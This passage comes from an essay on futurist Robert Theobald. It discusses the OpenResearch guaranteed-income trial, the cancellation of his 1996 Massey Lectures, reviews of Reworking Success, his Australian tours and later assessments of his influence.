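We also learn little from local projects about how most people would use their time if part of their income did not depend on a job. A large American trial has tested this directly. The 19th (2024) reported that the trial ran from 2020 to 2023 and was organized by OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was interested because he believed people may need some form of basic income as artificial intelligence replaces them in jobs. Theobald reasoned similarly in 1963.

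The researchers randomly chose 1,000 low-income people to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The participants lived in Texas and Illinois, and their average household income was $29,000 a year, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The larger payment was therefore worth about two-fifths of that income. Pathways to Work, an American government service that reviews evidence on employment programmes, gave the study's design its high rating. It lists 58% of the participants as employed, 57% as parents and 32% as having a disability.

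Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised January 2026) that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and that their labour market participation was about four percentage points lower. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Leisure grew more than any other use of time. Excluding the payments, a recipient's own income fell by about $2,000 a year relative to the comparison group. The two groups' payments differed by $11,400 a year, so recipients gave up about 18 cents of other income for each extra dollar they received.

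The payments had no significant effect on whether people completed degrees, although younger recipients may have pursued more formal education. Vivalt and colleagues concluded that other productive activities did not appear to make up for the reduction in paid work. That result makes a large move into volunteering unlikely. Recipients reported greater well-being than the comparison group in the first year, but not afterwards.

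Many reporters took the findings to mean that a guaranteed income makes people "less productive". Gerena (2024) rejected that reading in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*. Gerena runs UpTogether, a charity that gives cash to poor households, so has a stake in the question. Theobald would have objected for a different reason, since he wanted people to have more leisure. But he also hoped they would use the time to rebuild communities, and the trial offers little support for that hope. OpenResearch stresses that effects varied widely between people, so some recipients may have done what he hoped even though the average hardly changed.

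A three-year trial is a poor guide to how people would respond to a lifelong payment. Recipients who expect to need a job in the fourth year have good reason to keep the one they have, which would make the trial understate how much people would cut their hours. It could also overstate the cut, because someone who has long wanted a few months off may take them while the money lasts. Three years is also a short time to choose a course, win a place and finish a degree, especially for a parent.

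The trial left out the people Theobald complained about most, those who already had plenty and kept working for more "stuff". A family on $29,000 a year may need the extra money for rent or a car repair, so its choices are weak evidence of whether better-off households would trade pay for time. Theobald also designed his guaranteed income for a time when jobs were scarce, and they were not scarce for most of the trial. American employers were short of workers soon after the pandemic slump of 2020.

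The form of the payment was also different. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in a review of American pilot schemes, use a definition that covers any programme of "regular, unconditional cash payments". People in the trial kept the full $1,000 a month whatever they earned, so the payment did not reduce what they gained from taking a job. Theobald's original plan, with its 90% tax on earnings, would probably have reduced paid work considerably more than the trial did.

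Most importantly, the trial paid individuals, whereas Theobald's proposals concern communities. A recipient who wanted to start a neighbourhood workshop on a weekday would have found most of the neighbours at work. If everyone in a town had such an income, more people might join the workshop, employers might offer shorter weeks, and people might think differently about those without a job. To find out, researchers would have to pay a whole town and convince its residents that the payments were permanent, which no research budget could guarantee.

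## The cancelled lectures, the reviews and the readers

Theobald prepared five fifty-minute lectures for the Massey Lectures, a series on the public broadcaster, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC). Earlier speakers included Martin Luther King, Doris Lessing and Noam Chomsky. The series would have given Theobald a national audience after what The Spokesman-Review called decades of obscurity, but the CBC broadcast no Massey Lectures in 1996.

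### Why the lectures fell through

Theobald's publisher wrote that the lectures "were cancelled at the 11th hour" but gave no reason. Elizabeth Renzetti, who reviewed the book for Quill & Quire, found no explanation in it either. She mentioned an unnamed columnist who had written that the producers did not think the material was strong enough for such a prominent series.

The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Massey Lectures* gives a more neutral account. Lecturers negotiated their subject and structure with the producers of *Ideas*, the CBC programme that carries the series, and this sometimes led to disputes. In 1996 Theobald and the producers could not agree on a final manuscript. The biography on Virnig's memorial page mentions only that the CBC's invitation "was then cancelled". Theobald probably wrote the biography himself, since it switches at one point to the first person ("my appearances").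 In another version, which circulates online, he declined the invitation.

The encyclopedia's account is the best supported, because it comes from neither party and is compatible with most of the others. Producers who find a text weak ask for changes, and if the author refuses or his revisions don't satisfy them, there is no agreed manuscript. Only the story that Theobald declined is hard to reconcile with this account. His own biography contradicts that story, even though a writer would usually rather claim to have walked out than admit that a broadcaster dropped him. The story may be a loose description of a refusal to revise.

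None of these accounts records what the producers wanted changed, so it is unclear whether they objected to the evidence, the style or the conclusions. Political caution seems an unlikely reason, since the series had given five evenings to Chomsky. The CBC had no general objection to Theobald either. According to the same biography, in 1996, the year it turned down his lectures, it rebroadcast a thirteen-part series of interviews he had made for it in 1965. These may be the thirty-year-old tapes that, according to The Spokesman-Review, Canadian producers mistook for recordings made the year before.

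"The 11th hour" fairly describes the timing of the cancellation. Michael Valpy's column in The Globe and Mail, "The Massey Lectures you won't be hearing", appeared on 17 September 1996, about two months before the lectures would normally have aired. The CBC did not put on another speaker, so the series missed a year for the first time since 1986.

The cancellation probably lost Theobald many Canadian readers. Renzetti noted that John Ralston Saul's 1995 lectures were still on The Globe and Mail's best-seller list in July 1997. Theobald's book came out that April from a small press, without a national broadcast to promote it, and the 119-page hardback cost $44.95. The quarrel did bring the book some notice. Cameron Smith wrote about it in the Toronto Star on 29 March under the headline "The Massey Lecture we didn't hear".

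### Two reviewers

Renzetti partly sided with the producers. She thought Theobald skimmed over crucial issues that needed much deeper analysis, and she called the book "less a book of argument than exhortation". In her view, he had drawn a theoretical map of a more harmonious society without planning the routes or pointing out the pitfalls. She wrote that the task was so hard that even God would struggle to fit it into 119 pages, but she considered the destination worthwhile.

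Kenneth Westhues's review in the Catholic New Times was much warmer. Besides the economic history and the pages on reduced employment, he liked the autobiographical passages, which Renzetti did not mention.

The two disagree most sharply over the opening argument. Westhues wrote that Theobald had "shown" why economic growth can no longer be the measure of success, while Renzetti saw a leap in the reasoning. Renzetti has the better argument. A comparison of the years before and after 1973 can show that growth became harder to get and did less for ordinary families, but a reader could accept that and still conclude that governments should try harder to restore growth. The case for giving up growth also depends on believing that it is doing damage or has stopped being useful, and by Renzetti's account Theobald declared this at the outset.

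Westhues opened his review by telling how he came across the book, which gives some idea of who was reading it. The book he had wanted to review was taken, and he had two weeks left. He found Jane Buchan's book on southwestern Ontario in a shop and noticed New Society's titles in its bibliography. He then telephoned the Working Centre, a community organisation in Kitchener, where someone recommended Theobald and a colleague lent him a copy for three days. While he was deciding, a newsletter from Nova Scotia, Community Connections, arrived with a review of the same two books by Jim Lotz, a writer on community development. Westhues decided to follow Lotz's example.

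The book circulated among people who already worked on local projects, which is how Theobald thought ideas should spread. Two of the three known reviews came from within that circle. Renzetti, who reviewed it for the book trade, was the only outsider and the least persuaded of the three reviewers. No review in an academic journal has been found, so there is no sign that economists tested the book's claims when it appeared.

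### The "music" and the missing argument

Theobald expected critics to call the book thin. In a line that Renzetti quotes, he said he hoped readers would listen to "the 'music' behind my thinking" more than to the individual words.

The format of five radio lectures partly explains why *Reworking Success* treats its subjects so briefly, but other Massey lecturers worked within the same limits. The philosopher Charles Taylor's *The Malaise of Modernity*, from the 1991 series, is hardly longer, and philosophers still discuss it. Taylor spent most of his pages on one idea, the modern ideal of being true to oneself. Theobald took on work, the environment, social stability and how societies make decisions, which left little room for any of them.

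Theobald also had a principled reason for not handing out answers. His friend and colleague Robert Stilger told The Spokesman-Review that it is easy to become famous by blaming people articulately or by having "a ready list of things we must do", and that Theobald had always thought the problems too complex for that. The book has good reason to contain no national blueprint, since Theobald wanted residents to decide what their own towns should do.

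Modesty about solutions is a much weaker reason for leaving out the obstacles than for declining to choose a town's route. A writer who leaves that choice to the town can still warn that money will run short, that a council may block the plan or that the losers may refuse to accept the result. Such modesty also doesn't excuse a writer from arguing for his diagnosis, and Theobald stated his flatly, writing in the book that "our probable future is negative".

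Theobald's attitude to persuasion may explain more than his attitude to answers. In the first of his later radio talks, he told listeners that he would not convince them by argument if they were "not already in sympathy", and that he only wanted to remind them of what they knew. Several colleagues were urging him at the time to concentrate on hopeful possibilities. He replied that he began with the crises because people repeat old patterns out of habit and have to be "shaken out" of them. He was choosing his material for its effect on the audience, and according to The Christian Science Monitor he sometimes called himself "a secular preacher".

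That approach can work well in a room of activists, but it suits a national radio series badly because most listeners have not yet agreed to anything. A reader who has to attend to the music also cannot easily say which of the words are wrong. Renzetti's criticism therefore stands, except where she asks for a more detailed plan.

### Australia

Theobald had arranged a five-week tour of lectures and book signings in Australia for the autumn of 1997. A week before he left, doctors found that he had cancer of the oesophagus. He went anyway, and had nine hours of surgery in Spokane that November. The Spokesman-Review, which interviewed him just before the operation, wrote that he had wanted to learn from the tour whether he still had anything to say after forty years.

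Both business managers and activists came to hear him, and the book rose to No. 8 on "the best-seller list", according to the newspaper. The article does not name the list, so it could have been a national ranking or one shop's. It also does not give the week or the number of copies sold.

Even a national ranking would be a poor guide to readership, because best-seller lists usually compare one week's sales and a signing tour concentrates sales in a few weeks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a touring author sells 2,000 copies in five weeks and almost none afterwards. Those 400 copies a week might be enough to reach the list. Another book that sells 100 copies a week all year would never appear on it, even though it sells 5,200 copies in total.

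The tours and books that followed the first tour are better evidence of demand, since organisers and publishers do not usually repeat something that has failed. According to the biography on Virnig's page, Theobald made extended tours each year until 1999, spoke in almost every Australian state, and published two more books there, *We DO Have Future Choices* and *Visions and Pathways for the 21st Century*.

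The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) also broadcast the *Reworking Success* lectures nationally, and several Canadian stations carried them. If the ABC used much the same text, the CBC's doubts must have been about whether the lectures met the standard of the Massey series, since another public broadcaster thought the material good enough to air. The ABC later broadcast the six talks of *The Healing Century*. According to NewStories, an organisation that Theobald and Stilger founded, the theme of these talks came from a speech Theobald was invited to give to the Ontario Arts Council in early 1998, after his operation. None of these accounts records who at the ABC invited him or why.

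Theobald succeeded in Australia partly because people there worked for it. Paul Gardner, an academic, met him by chance in 1996 at Queen's University in Ontario, where Theobald was giving a lunchtime talk. The talk strongly affected Helen Gardner, who then spent much of her volunteer time for three years promoting his ideas in Australia. Another supporter, Charles Brass, wrote of "the little whirlwind we started in Australia". Readers in Canada lent one another the book, but there is little sign that anyone there organised on this scale.

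Most of those meetings had sympathetic audiences. An event planned for his last visit, in 1999, might have been different. He was to debate a Professor Blainey, presumably the historian Geoffrey Blainey, in public at RMIT, a university in Melbourne, but the organisers cancelled the debate at the last minute.

### What readers did with it

In Theobald's obituary in The Seattle Times, Stilger called him one of the most influential futurists of the century. The claim deserves some caution because Stilger had worked with him for about thirty years. Stilger was also The Spokesman-Review's main source on Theobald's character and gifts, and he is married to Virnig, who led the memorial service, so much of the public praise from those years comes from one household.

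The messages that Virnig collected come from a far wider group, though people writing to a dying man were unlikely to criticise his book. The useful ones give specific examples of his influence. Jane Schwager was designing a training programme called Sydney Leadership when she met Theobald about two years before his death, and she described their conversation over a meal as "a seminal moment in the crafting of the program". He later spoke on its first day and advised participants to begin with small changes within their reach. Angie Mulgrew, who had come across his work in Queensland, took it with her to a job with the city safety committee in Winnipeg, and thanked him for "the frameworks and tools that were missing".

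These people credit Theobald with changing what they did, which is stronger evidence of his influence than sales or good reviews. But they are describing his talks and his company at least as much as *Reworking Success*, and the effects are on individual careers and one training course. Neither Virnig's collection nor the obituaries name a council or parliament that made a different decision because of the book, so they don't show that it changed how communities govern themselves. Clive Hulett, a subscriber to an e-mail list in Western Australia, may have been more typical. He admired Theobald's clear thinking and confessed to being "disappointed by my inertia", which he suspected most people shared.

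### Later judgements

In a tribute published in The Christian Science Monitor in March 2000, Stephen Silha wrote that Theobald's *An Alternative Future for America*, which a friend gave him in 1970, had changed his life. He did not mention *Reworking Success*. He praised Theobald for answering every call and query within three days and for getting involved wherever he lived, but acknowledged that Theobald did not always live up to his own ideals and that the two had stopped speaking for a time.

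Silha also wrote, wrongly, that President Nixon later put the guaranteed income into practice in modified form. Nixon proposed a Family Assistance Plan in 1969, and the House of Representatives passed it, but the Senate never did. The plan would have paid $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income, half of what Theobald had first proposed, and would have required many of the adults to register for work. The biography on Virnig's page more carefully calls Theobald's 1960s books "forerunners" of the plan. They came first, but so did Friedman's negative income tax, which the plan resembles more closely.

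The most independent of the later verdicts came from Damien Broderick, an Australian writer of science fiction and popular science who knew Theobald only through a few e-mails. In a message to a mailing list on 31 December 1999, he recalled admiring Theobald's "careful analysis" of the guaranteed income in the 1960s. When he wrote *The Spike*, his book about accelerating technology, Broderick found he could reuse almost everything he had written about the guaranteed income thirty years before, and he thought the ideas had become more urgent. He disliked Theobald's late work, which he felt had taken a "somewhat 'new age' direction" in the years when Theobald was dying, though Theobald disputed that description.

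The vocabulary of the radio talks supports Broderick, since they are full of healing, consciousness and spiritual crisis. Theobald admitted that the word "spirituality" was "still booby-trapped for many people". But the change began before his illness. Virnig opened the memorial service with lines from *Reworking Success* about living in expectation of grace and finding it "daily, even hourly", and that book was in the shops about half a year before Theobald's diagnosis.
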